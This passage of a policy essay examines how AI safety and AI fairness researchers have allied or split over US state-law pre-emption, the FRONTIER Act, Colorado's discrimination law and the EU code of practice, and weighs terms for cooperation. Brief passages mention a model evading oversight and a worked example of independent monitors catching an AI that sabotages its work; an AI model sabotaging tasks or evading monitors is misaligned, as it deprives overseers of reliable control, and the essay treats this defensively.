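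Voters' opinions may already have changed White House policy on AI. Dispatches attributes Trump's turn towards some regulation by March 2026 partly to discontent with technology billionaires ahead of the November midterm elections. The measures it describes first covered children's safety and electricity bills, and a June order then added security checks on the most powerful models before release. Safety advocates can support all three of these popular causes without taking a position on race.

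### Non-partisan, right or left

PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the largest AI systems, tries not to side with either party. Its director, Holly Elmore, came to AI safety through effective altruism. The group welcomes interest from both Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. It campaigns on issues that have supporters on both sides, such as letting states regulate AI and giving towns a say over data centres. It now has affiliated groups in 32 American cities.

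This approach works only while the agenda stays narrow. DeSantis and Sanders can agree that Washington shouldn't stop states from making rules. They would be less likely to agree on a rule that makes employers check hiring software for racial bias, so a group that needs both men's support will be reluctant to ask for one.

Other safety researchers want to seek conservative support directly. Cameron Berg, Judd Rosenblatt and colleagues at the technology company AE Studio argued for this in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, posted on LessWrong after Trump won the 2024 election. They expected Republicans to govern during a critical period for advanced AI, and they had already been pitching ideas to Republican lawmakers. In their earlier survey, fewer than 2% of effective altruists and alignment researchers had described themselves as conservative. A community like that can easily alienate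 Republicans without noticing, even if it has nothing to do with fairness research.

Their case doesn't require anyone to attack fairness research. But an advocate who gets Republicans to listen by presenting safety as the sensible alternative to "woke" AI would confirm what many ethics researchers already suspect. The tie to one party could also become a burden once the other wins, as the institute's origins under Biden did.

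The case for siding with the left is that both communities face the same opponent. In January 2024, Garrison Lovely argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that the real contest was between companies chasing profit and civil society groups whose values get in the way of it. On that view, people who fear extinction and people who fear discrimination are on the same side, even if they dislike each other. Lovely granted that there were trade-offs between the two concerns.

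Stop AI, a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area, is one example of such politics in practice. One of its leaders, Matthew Hall, told Dispatches that he hadn't understood the existential threat when he joined. After Trump's re-election he had wanted a mass movement capable of a general strike, and Stop AI appealed to him because it wanted one before automation took away workers' bargaining power. He and a colleague once gave a talk on AI and labour to five people at a public library. The group has about a dozen active members, far fewer than PauseAI US. Its small size may be due more to its tactics than its politics, since its founders left PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest.

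Sun has watched a broader coalition form that nobody in AI safety designed. It includes trade unions that fear job losses, green campaigners who oppose new data centres, conservatives who dislike chatbots as companions, and people who want states to keep the power to make their own rules. The safety community is split on whether the coalition distracts from the worst risks. Sun thinks it may well waste some energy, but that a broad political movement can coexist with precise policy work. Fairness researchers could join such a coalition more easily than a campaign run from Berkeley, because its members don't have to accept each other's reasons.

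### The statement against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute made the most ambitious attempt to cross party lines on 22 October 2025, when it published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. Hinton and Bengio also signed, which gave the statement scientific credibility.

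Its short preamble mentions lost jobs, civil liberties, dignity, national security and extinction, but not discrimination. The institute's 2023 pause letter didn't mention discrimination either, so the omission may not have been a concession to Bannon. Still, he and Rice probably wouldn't have agreed on a sentence about systemic racism.

The signers who made the news came from politics, entertainment, religion and the safety side of AI research, and none was known for work on fairness. This doesn't show that fairness researchers refused to sign, since they may have been busy or never asked. But Timnit Gebru's complaint that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent suggests one reason to stay away. A ban on superintelligence treats it as something companies might really build, so a researcher who thinks this is sales talk would see signing as helping companies market their systems.

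The statement therefore shows that people as far apart politically as Bannon and Rice can share a concern about advanced AI. Because the institute published only one version, we can't know whether a version that also covered discrimination would have lost Bannon or won over anyone from FAccT.

### Allies lost by keeping a distance

Avoiding fairness researchers also loses political support, a loss that is easier to overlook because the help is never offered. When Britain removed bias from its AI institute's remit, Birtwistle objected, while Amodei responded graciously. Each such episode strengthens the old complaint that AI safety does well when companies and governments want to stop hearing about present harms. Safety advocates who stay silent may keep a minister's goodwill but lose the help of civil rights groups when a bill needs support.

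American state committees on AI have written about discrimination but not about AI pursuing its own goals. An advocate who can talk about both can start with a subject those legislators are already interested in, while one who refuses to discuss bias for fear of seeming partisan has to start with the subject they know least about.

Which cost is larger depends on the legislature. Suppose advocates can propose a law that makes developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities, or a wider version that also requires tests for discrimination. The wider version gains Democrats and loses Republicans. These vote counts are invented:

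| Chamber | Votes needed | Safety tests only | Safety and discrimination tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 Democrats, 53 Republicans | 60 of 100 | 38 + 25 = 63, passes | 46 + 12 = 58, fails |
| 60 Democrats, 20 Republicans | 41 of 80 | 33 + 5 = 38, fails | 50 + 1 = 51, passes |

Adding fairness provisions makes the bill fail in the first chamber, which resembles the US Senate in requiring 60 votes for most laws, while leaving them out makes it fail in the second. An advocate who works in both chambers needs Republicans in the first and civil rights groups in the second, and each set of allies can read what the advocate tells the other. A researcher who only wants to borrow a fairness audit has much less of this problem, because hardly any senators will read the paper.

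## Alliances and splits over AI laws

Real bills are a better test of a coalition than hypothetical vote counts, because organizations have to decide whether to sign a letter. Civil rights, consumer and labour groups, along with a few research institutes, do most of the lobbying on the fairness side. These groups and AI safety groups have helped defeat the same proposals several times, but they have seldom campaigned together for a law.

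### The ban on state AI laws

In the United States, a federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any rule on AI for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. The Senate's version would have made states choose between regulating AI and receiving federal money for broadband.

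The technology industry and other groups wanted the ban. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as the National Apartment Association, which represents landlords.

The opponents were even more varied. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the House Freedom Caucus and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, both firmly on the right, opposed the ban too. CalMatters (2025) also lists the Teamsters union, the civil rights organization NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals.

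AI safety groups coordinated closely with child safety groups. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, announced a letter from 77 organizations. It led the effort with two other youth and child safety groups, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, and with Encode, which began as a campaign against biased algorithms and now sponsors AI safety bills. By 28 June, the same four groups had the support of more than 140 organizations (Encode AI, 2025). Encode and Common Sense Media also worked with Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a safety lobby run by Brad Carson, on a letter from state lawmakers. The letter's lead signatories were a Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

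Civil rights groups wrote their own letter, which Axios revealed on 12 June in *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025). The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organizations, led its 60 signers, none of which was an AI safety group. They mainly cited discrimination, writing that automated systems had told landlords to exclude qualified Black and Latino renters and that six of the seven people known to have been misidentified by face recognition were Black. They also warned that the ban could stop Colorado, Washington and Virginia from enforcing their rules on testing face recognition.

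### One target, two letters

On 30 June, the day before the vote, more than 130 organizations sent senators another letter. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI were listed first. Nine of the 60 civil rights signers also signed this letter, including the NAACP, Access Now and the American Association of People with Disabilities. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, signed too. The list included both the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and Gary Marcus, who later called extinction scenarios absurd fantasies.

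This cooperation was real but limited. The 30 June letter dealt with children, artists and consumers. Its signers mentioned neither racial discrimination nor loss of control, so each community was supporting an argument that was not its own. Neither Timnit Gebru's institute nor the Algorithmic Justice League was on either list, though they may have signed other letters. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns on technology policy, had separately gathered more than 140 organizations.

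The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* presented this variety as a strength, which it probably was for a campaign against a single clause. In a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, Carson said the ban mobilized people everywhere because it threatened so many popular laws.

### How the ban fell

The outcome turned on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives the sequence:

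1. On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed a compromise with Ted Cruz, the senator leading the push for the ban. It would last five years, and would not apply to laws protecting children or artists' voices and likenesses.
2. That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group close to AI safety, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work.
3. On Monday, advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate's leaders. Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, both influential on the populist right, reportedly phoned Blackburn's office.
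4. Late on Monday, Blackburn withdrew from the deal and backed an amendment to remove the ban. Cruz gave up and endorsed the amendment too.

The wording of the exemptions was flawed because it let a state keep a child safety law only if the law put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law written to restrain chatbots burdens AI systems by design, so a company could have challenged almost any such law in court.

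The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. The victory was less secure than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted with the majority. He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He had a motive to say so, but he may have been right.

Cruz also tried to make opposition to the ban look partisan. He blamed "radical left-wing groups" who wanted "to mandate woke AI", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, and did not mention the 17 Republican governors who also opposed the ban. The charge achieved nothing, and few Republican senators can have feared it when Bannon and those governors were on the same side as the NAACP.

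Transformer credits Encode, ARI and LawAI with helping to change Blackburn's mind, but considers the result a victory more for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety. It speculates that a ban covering only laws about extreme risks would have passed. This cannot be tested, but the compromise Blackburn first accepted supports it, because that deal exempted laws on children and artists but not laws on catastrophic risks or discrimination. The safety and fairness communities each won because allies with other priorities happened to need the same vote.

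Some safety advocates recognized this but were not very gracious about it. The LessWrong post *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* complained that Blackburn was worrying about "the wrong threats", such as child safety, but agreed with her that if Congress can't do the job, it shouldn't stop others from doing it.

### The alliance after the vote

Republican leaders tried again late in 2025 by attaching the ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress organized a letter of objection from more than 250 organizations, including Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Friends of the Earth. After Republicans dropped the plan, ARI thanked a coalition of "state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers, and other public advocates", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

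Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. Maya Wiley, president of The Leadership Conference, called the plan "another free pass for tech companies" (The Leadership Conference, 2025). Wiley and other civil rights leaders wanted strong federal protections first, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order*. The order didn't deter the states much; six months later they were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

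Safety advocates faced a harder test in June 2026, because this time Congress offered them something in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading oversight, or pay up to $1 million a day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes both provisions.

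This draft came closer than the other federal proposals to trading fairness rules for safety rules. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "trades away" state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". That overstates the loss, because a state could still have punished an employer for using biased hiring software. But the draft would have overridden some laws that ethics researchers wanted. Trahan's office confirmed that these included a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had asked for laws of this kind in 2023. The draft might also have overridden a state rule requiring developers to guard against discrimination.

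Safety advocates rejected the offer. Carson called pre-emption a "generational mistake", and ARI paid for advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the draft because states were already doing more for children and consumers. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock judged the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed but still "net-negative", because it would override so many state laws.

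Consumer and labour groups opposed the draft separately. On 18 June they and others sent Congress a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). Check My Ads lists Data & Society and Common Sense Media among the signers. They did not object to a national law, writing, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it" (quoted in Consumer Federation of America, 2026).

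The safety groups had their own reason to refuse, because the draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Their refusal is therefore weak evidence of solidarity.

### A narrower bill and a floor

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the safety part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply only to developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. States would lose power only over the catastrophic risks of frontier models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

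The change won over several critics. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", and Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Both quotes appear in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The release quotes no civil rights organization, though releases of this kind include only praise. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was less satisfied, objecting in a statement that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model.

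Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had signed the civil rights letter in 2025, opposed the June draft but backed the July bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* presents this support in a favorable light, but the support still shows that a group can defend civil rights laws and back a bill that deals only with catastrophe.

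Other civil rights groups wanted a different law. In July, The Leadership Conference (2026) asked a commission of House Democrats for three things the FRONTIER Act did not offer: mandatory bias testing; liability when a system harms one group more than others, even unintentionally; and the exclusion of "any preemption language".

Trahan moved closer to that position on 19 November by announcing that the bill's pre-emption clause would become a floor, which would let states set stricter rules. New York's new safety law, for example, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, New York could keep its 72 hours and states with no rule would gain one, whereas a ceiling would force New York to accept 15 days.

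Trahan has not yet released the full text. A floor may please the bill's critics but lose it other votes, since companies wanted pre-emption to get one set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether the industry would accept any floor. Democrats will control the House in the new Congress that meets in January, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before then.

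### Laws for different harms

State AI laws are split in much the same way as the two communities. California, New York and Illinois passed laws about catastrophic risks from AI, and Colorado passed one about discrimination. The details below about the New York and California laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about the Illinois audits come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

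| Law | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
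| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of AI take care to avoid discrimination in important decisions | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Companies tell people about automated decisions and offer limited ways to challenge them | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Laws about catastrophe usually leave out discrimination because of how they define harm. The Great American AI Act, for example, counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. If a popular hiring model wrongly rejected 200,000 women and each lost $10,000 in wages, the total loss would be $2 billion. The definition would exclude this loss, however large, because it involves no deaths, injuries or property damage.

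### What happened to Colorado's act

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and education. Companies had to take care to avoid discrimination, run programmes to manage the risk, assess the effects of their systems and report to the attorney general. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it with reservations and then spent two years asking the legislature to change it. He also supported the federal ban that would have made it unenforceable.

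In December 2024, 13 organizations, none of them an AI safety group, signed the *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* (Consumer Federation of America, 2024), which welcomed the act and offered to help improve it. The accompanying slides list six Colorado groups, including the state's American Civil Liberties Union and three labour organizations, and seven national ones, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC).

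Businesses lobbied hard against the act. Consumer Reports (2025) complained that technology companies and investors kept demanding new concessions, and said that rewarding them with a delay would be a mistake. The legislature nonetheless postponed the act from February to June 2026. By August 2025, even the act's defenders supported a much weaker replacement from the senator who had written the original (Pluribus News, *Consumer, labor groups back plan to replace Colorado AI law*), but the legislature did not pass it.

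In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and two weeks later the federal government moved to join the suit. The Justice Department (2026) argued that it is unconstitutional to make companies prevent unintentional differences between races or sexes while exempting measures that promote diversity. One of its officials said the act made companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Trump's order on federal purchases used much the same language.

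Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. It also drops the bias audits and the diversity provision that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains that people still have a right to know about automated decisions, to correct wrong information and, in some cases, to get human review. Many industries are exempt, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

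The difference matters most when a system is accurate about each person but unfair to a group, like the landlord's formula that penalizes past eviction cases. Under the 2024 act, the landlord would have had to check whether the formula rejected Black applicants more often. Under the new law, a rejected applicant can have a mistaken eviction record corrected, but she has nothing to correct if the record is accurate, and she can't see how the formula treats other applicants.

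Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". Colorado may have retreated because its act affected so many businesses. The act applied to ordinary lenders, employers and landlords, who have political allies in every legislature, while the frontier safety laws apply to a handful of companies. Partisanship among Colorado's own leaders can't explain the retreat, since Rodriguez and Polis are both Democrats.

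AI safety groups had helped protect the act in July 2025 by fighting the federal ban, but they did not defend it in Colorado. It might still have failed with their support, and they had little experience of employment or housing law to offer. But allies will not seem very committed if they help save a state's right to pass a law and then ignore the law itself. Fairplay, a partner in the campaign against the ban, did get involved later. In October, it joined EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America in asking Colorado for stronger rules under the new law and another on chatbots, according to EPIC. Companies still have to prepare for the new law, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules*, considers narrower than the old one but still significant.

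### Europe's list of risks

The European Union's AI Act covers both AI safety and bias. Its rules on the "systemic" risks of general-purpose models needed more detail, so independent experts drafted a code of practice that developers could sign to show they complied. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

In the November 2024 first draft, the experts listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In the March 2025 third draft, they cut the compulsory list to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They moved discrimination to a list of further risks that companies could consider.

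Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, including Brando Benifei, protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights voluntary. Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting that same month because it thought the code neglected people's right to reliable information. Benifei had earlier shared some of AI safety advocates' concerns. In April 2023, he and other members answered the pause letter with their own, in which they disagreed with its more alarming statements but accepted that powerful AI needed urgent political attention.

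The experts had a legal argument for the shorter list. The Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models, but small, old models discriminate too. The Act also has separate rules for AI used in hiring and credit, though these fall mainly on the companies that build or use a particular product, not on the developer who trained the model inside it.

In the final code, published in July 2025, the experts kept the four compulsory risks but told companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. A company must therefore consider whether its model could cause large-scale discrimination, but may conclude that it couldn't. However, it must always assess the risk of loss of control.

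When the code was ready to sign, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. xAI later sued Colorado over its discrimination law, and its founder, Elon Musk, had signed the pause letter. Ethics researchers who suspect that companies prefer rules about distant dangers could cite xAI as a strong example, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code.

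### An organization that crossed over

Encode began as a fairness group. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computer-assisted predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. She feared the predictions would be racially biased. Voters rejected the measure that November.

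By 2024 Encode was one of the sponsors of SB 1047, California's first bill on catastrophic AI risks. (In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and helps shape it.) Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Encode co-sponsored SB 53, a milder bill, which Newsom signed. The organization was dropping "Justice" from its name around then. Common Sense Media's May 2025 announcement calls it "Encode AI" in the headline and "Encode Justice" in the first sentence.

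The move brought Encode influence. It can claim credit for a state law, it led two of the largest letters against the federal ban, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act quote its opinion of their bill. The move also brought Encode into conflict with OpenAI. After Encode filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company, OpenAI sent Encode and Calvin subpoenas demanding documents, including private messages. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics while SB 53 was before the legislature. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, had funded them. Encode denied that he had.

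It is harder to tell what Encode lost among its original allies. It did not sign the Leadership Conference's letter in 2025 or the letter in support of Colorado's act. The second absence is striking because Encode was founded to oppose biased predictions, and Colorado's act is the country's main law against them. But perhaps nobody asked it to sign, and a small group can't work on every state's laws. The NAACP and Data & Society still put their names under Encode's on 30 June 2025, so any loss of trust did not prevent cooperation.

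Encode now shares more campaigns with child safety groups than with civil rights groups. Other organizations may also find child safety a practical issue to work on, because legislators from both parties want to protect children from chatbots, and a group can work on it without first deciding whether bias or extinction matters more.

### When the groups join forces

A common opponent has brought the two sides together each time, but the kind of task also matters. To block the ban, they only had to oppose it. A Baptist worried about pornography and a lawyer worried about tenant screening could send senators different letters and both be satisfied with the result. To pass a law, they would have to agree on a text, and then on whose provisions to drop if they didn't have enough votes.

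The two communities have split less neatly over which risks laws should cover. In Europe, leaving discrimination off the code's compulsory list caused a quarrel because the code was the main guide to what developers of general-purpose models had to do. In the United States, a narrow list sometimes helped a bill win support. Public Knowledge came round to the FRONTIER Act because it covered so little that it left other state laws alone. Fairness advocates have more to fear from a short list when federal law also bars states from adding the risks Congress omitted.

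Colorado fits neither pattern because safety groups took no part in the debate over its 2024 act. No list there pitted safety against fairness, and no safety group is known to have argued against the act. Most of the academic papers similarly leave out the other community. The rewritten FRONTIER Act could show whether civil rights groups have stayed away for a similar reason. If the final text keeps the floor, they could support the bill without giving up any state law, and any that still held back would probably do so because the bill contains nothing they asked for.

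## Proposed terms for working together

A common opponent was enough to unite groups against the ban on state AI laws, but they would need to agree on terms to keep cooperating beyond a single vote. The terms proposed so far range from being polite in public to reviewing each other's papers.

### A truce on insults

The least demanding proposal, which also came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that each side stop disparaging the other in public. The ethicist Wendell Wallach made the case to a wider audience in Carnegie Council's *Silicon Valley is knowingly violating ethical AI principles* (2023), published in May, a week before the statement on extinction.

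Wallach's example was a quarrel over ChatGPT. Senator Chris Murphy had written on Twitter, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." AI researchers and ethicists told him he misunderstood the technology and was spreading hype. Murphy replied that one critic's comments would "stop people like me from engaging in conversation". Wallach thought Murphy's concerns were valid and that the critic was right to ask whether Murphy had picked the right issues. But he feared companies would find it easier to dismiss ethics if its advocates seemed divided.

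In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) describe how policymakers who watch experts quarrel may stop treating them as a source of knowledge and start treating them as rival interest groups. Their example is nanotechnology, where a public debate between Drexler and Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field. They say only that such divisions may have reduced the field's influence on policy, so the example is suggestive at best.

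Ethics researchers would give up more than safety researchers under a truce, because public criticism is one of their few ways to pressure richer organizations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, accept that confrontation can usefully reveal whose evidence counts, who decides what "real" safety work is, and how money shapes the debate. Safety researchers would mainly have to stop dismissing ethics researchers as people who deny what AI can do. Politicians like Murphy would listen more to both sides.

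A sensible truce would forbid attacks on motives and allow all other criticism. An ethics researcher could still write that a company's tests had missed a racial bias, but not that its safety team was only pretending to care. However, some of the most important disagreements are about motives. Timnit Gebru's claim that executives talk about superintelligence to escape liability would break the truce, though it may be true of some of them. The truce would also be unenforceable, because neither community has leaders who can agree to it on the community's behalf, and one angry, widely read post could end it.

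### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reasons

Stix and Maas propose that the two communities support the same policies for different reasons. They borrow the concept of an *incompletely theorized agreement* from constitutional law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed it in the 1990s to explain how judges who disagree about legal theory can still agree on how to decide a case. Stix and Maas credit such agreements with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

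They recommend this approach when two conditions hold: nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon, and a practical problem can't wait. They suggest four areas of AI policy where it might work:

- norms for publishing research that others could misuse;
- limits on military AI;
- protection against disinformation made with AI;
- limits on opaque systems that steer people's behaviour.

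An ethics researcher might support the last of these because companies exploit personal data, and a longtermist might support it because one generation could use such systems to impose its values on all later ones. The suggestion about disinformation is less attractive now, because the Trump administration has turned against such work and a joint campaign would hurt its backers politically in the United States.

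Stix and Maas support their case with history. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed missile defences kept to concrete policy goals and built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, which helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But those scientists also shared an understanding of how nuclear deterrence worked. Their success is evidence that presenting a united front helps, but not that a coalition can hold together when its members have different reasons. The campaign against the ban on state AI laws is better evidence for that.

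Independent audits show how such an agreement could work. Suppose a law required every frontier developer to pay for an outside audit of each new model. Safety researchers would support it because a company racing its rivals may overlook a dangerous ability, and ethics researchers would support it because the same company may overlook discrimination. Both would want an auditor whom the company can't choose or dismiss, and who has full access to the model and must publish the results. They could agree on these terms without discussing whether superintelligence is possible.

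The difficulty starts when they divide up the auditor's time. Suppose the law funds 1,000 hours, and the two sides settle on 500 for dangerous abilities and 500 for discrimination. Each side gives up half of the audit it would have designed, in return for a law it might never have passed alone. A year later, a new model turns out to be good at helping amateurs make viruses. Safety advocates want 900 hours for biology, which would leave 100 for discrimination. The two sides never discussed why each subject deserved 500 hours, so they have no agreed way to decide whether to change the split. Stix and Maas warn that these agreements can be brittle in this way, because people who skip the underlying argument don't know where their agreement ends.

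Stix and Maas describe two other ways an agreement could fail. First, it could be too vague. A certification scheme with named tests commits a developer to something, but a principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" does not. If the two sides agree only that companies should hold "appropriate" audits, they have stopped debating their principles without gaining any policy, which Stix and Maas consider the worst outcome. Second, the agreement could come too early. A quick deal on audits could end a discussion that might have led both sides to decide that regulators should be able to block a model's release.

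*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how broad such an agreement can be. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and safety groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Its aim is "keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence". A teacher could take that to mean keeping her job, and ControlAI could take it to mean preventing superintelligence, so the supporters may not find out how far they agree until somebody drafts a bill.

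American states have so far treated the two kinds of audit separately. Advocates who want a joint policy could ask Illinois to add discrimination tests to its frontier audits, since the auditors will be examining the companies anyway.

### Joint work on named problems

Research partners need to agree on their methods and on what would count as an answer, as well as on a policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend five problems for joint work. They leave aside whether the communities or their philosophies could merge, but they expect shared projects to bring some of the people together.

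| Problem | What a joint project could produce | Where it could break down |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of evaluations | A shared standard for what a test can establish | One side may trust laboratory tests while the other wants evidence from the people affected |
| Clashes between safeguards | A record of which safeguards weaken others, and who is harmed | Knowing who is harmed doesn't settle which safeguard to relax |
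| Open models | Evidence on both misuse and dependence on a few companies | People would still disagree about how much central control is acceptable |
| Many interacting systems | Tests for collusion and shared faults | Few researchers in either community work on this |
| Public oversight of races between developers | Rules on audits and incident reports that no competitor can avoid | Companies and governments may not keep their promises |

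Filters that remove harmless text in a dialect are one example of clashes between safeguards, but there are others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof by Ghazi and colleagues that making a system both robust and private is harder than making it only one of these. They also quote Kapoor and colleagues' argument that the published weights of open models protect users if a company changes its strategy. A safety researcher who has thought only about attackers could easily miss that benefit.

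Only six of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh analysed for these themes discuss the safety of many AI systems together, but one calculation can serve both communities. Suppose ten employers each use a different model to screen applicants, and each model wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. If the models' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same model and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is one in ten.

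A safety researcher can use this reasoning to plan how to catch an AI system that sabotages its work. If two independent monitors each miss 5% of attempts, only 0.25% will get past both. Two copies of the same monitor will miss the same attempts, so 5% will still get past both.

Safety researchers might find partners on oversight among their critics. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss public oversight, a much larger share than among the ethics papers that try to connect the fields. The numbers are small, and the difference could be due to chance. Still, a researcher who attacks AI safety may have useful ideas about who should audit a developer.

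For joint projects, ethics researchers would have to spend time on systems that don't exist yet, and safety researchers on harms that don't threaten humanity's survival. In return, each group would learn methods it might otherwise reinvent. Such projects need no formal agreement between the communities, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment showed. But a successful project wouldn't settle the political question, because researchers could measure exactly how much an open model helps attackers and auditors and still disagree about whether to publish it.

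### Shared benchmarks, conferences and reviewers

Roytburg and Miller propose changes to institutions. They want benchmarks that test safety and fairness together, for example by requiring a model to resist jailbreaks while treating different groups equally. Suppose two models get these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 98% | 94% |
| Harmless requests refused, first group | 2% | 4% |
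| Harmless requests refused, second group | 12% | 5% |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 1 point |

If the safety score is the share of harmful requests blocked and the fairness score is 100 minus the gap, Model A scores 98 and 90, and Model B scores 94 and 99. With equal weights, B wins by 96.5 to 94. If safety counts three times as much as fairness, A wins by 96 to 95.25, so whoever sets the weights can decide the winner. Separate pass marks would remove the need for weights, but someone would still have to choose the marks. If a model must block 95% of harmful requests and keep the gap within 5 points, both models fail. Each community would give up the power to call a model good by its own measure alone, and would get a result that developers couldn't present as a success without addressing both measures.

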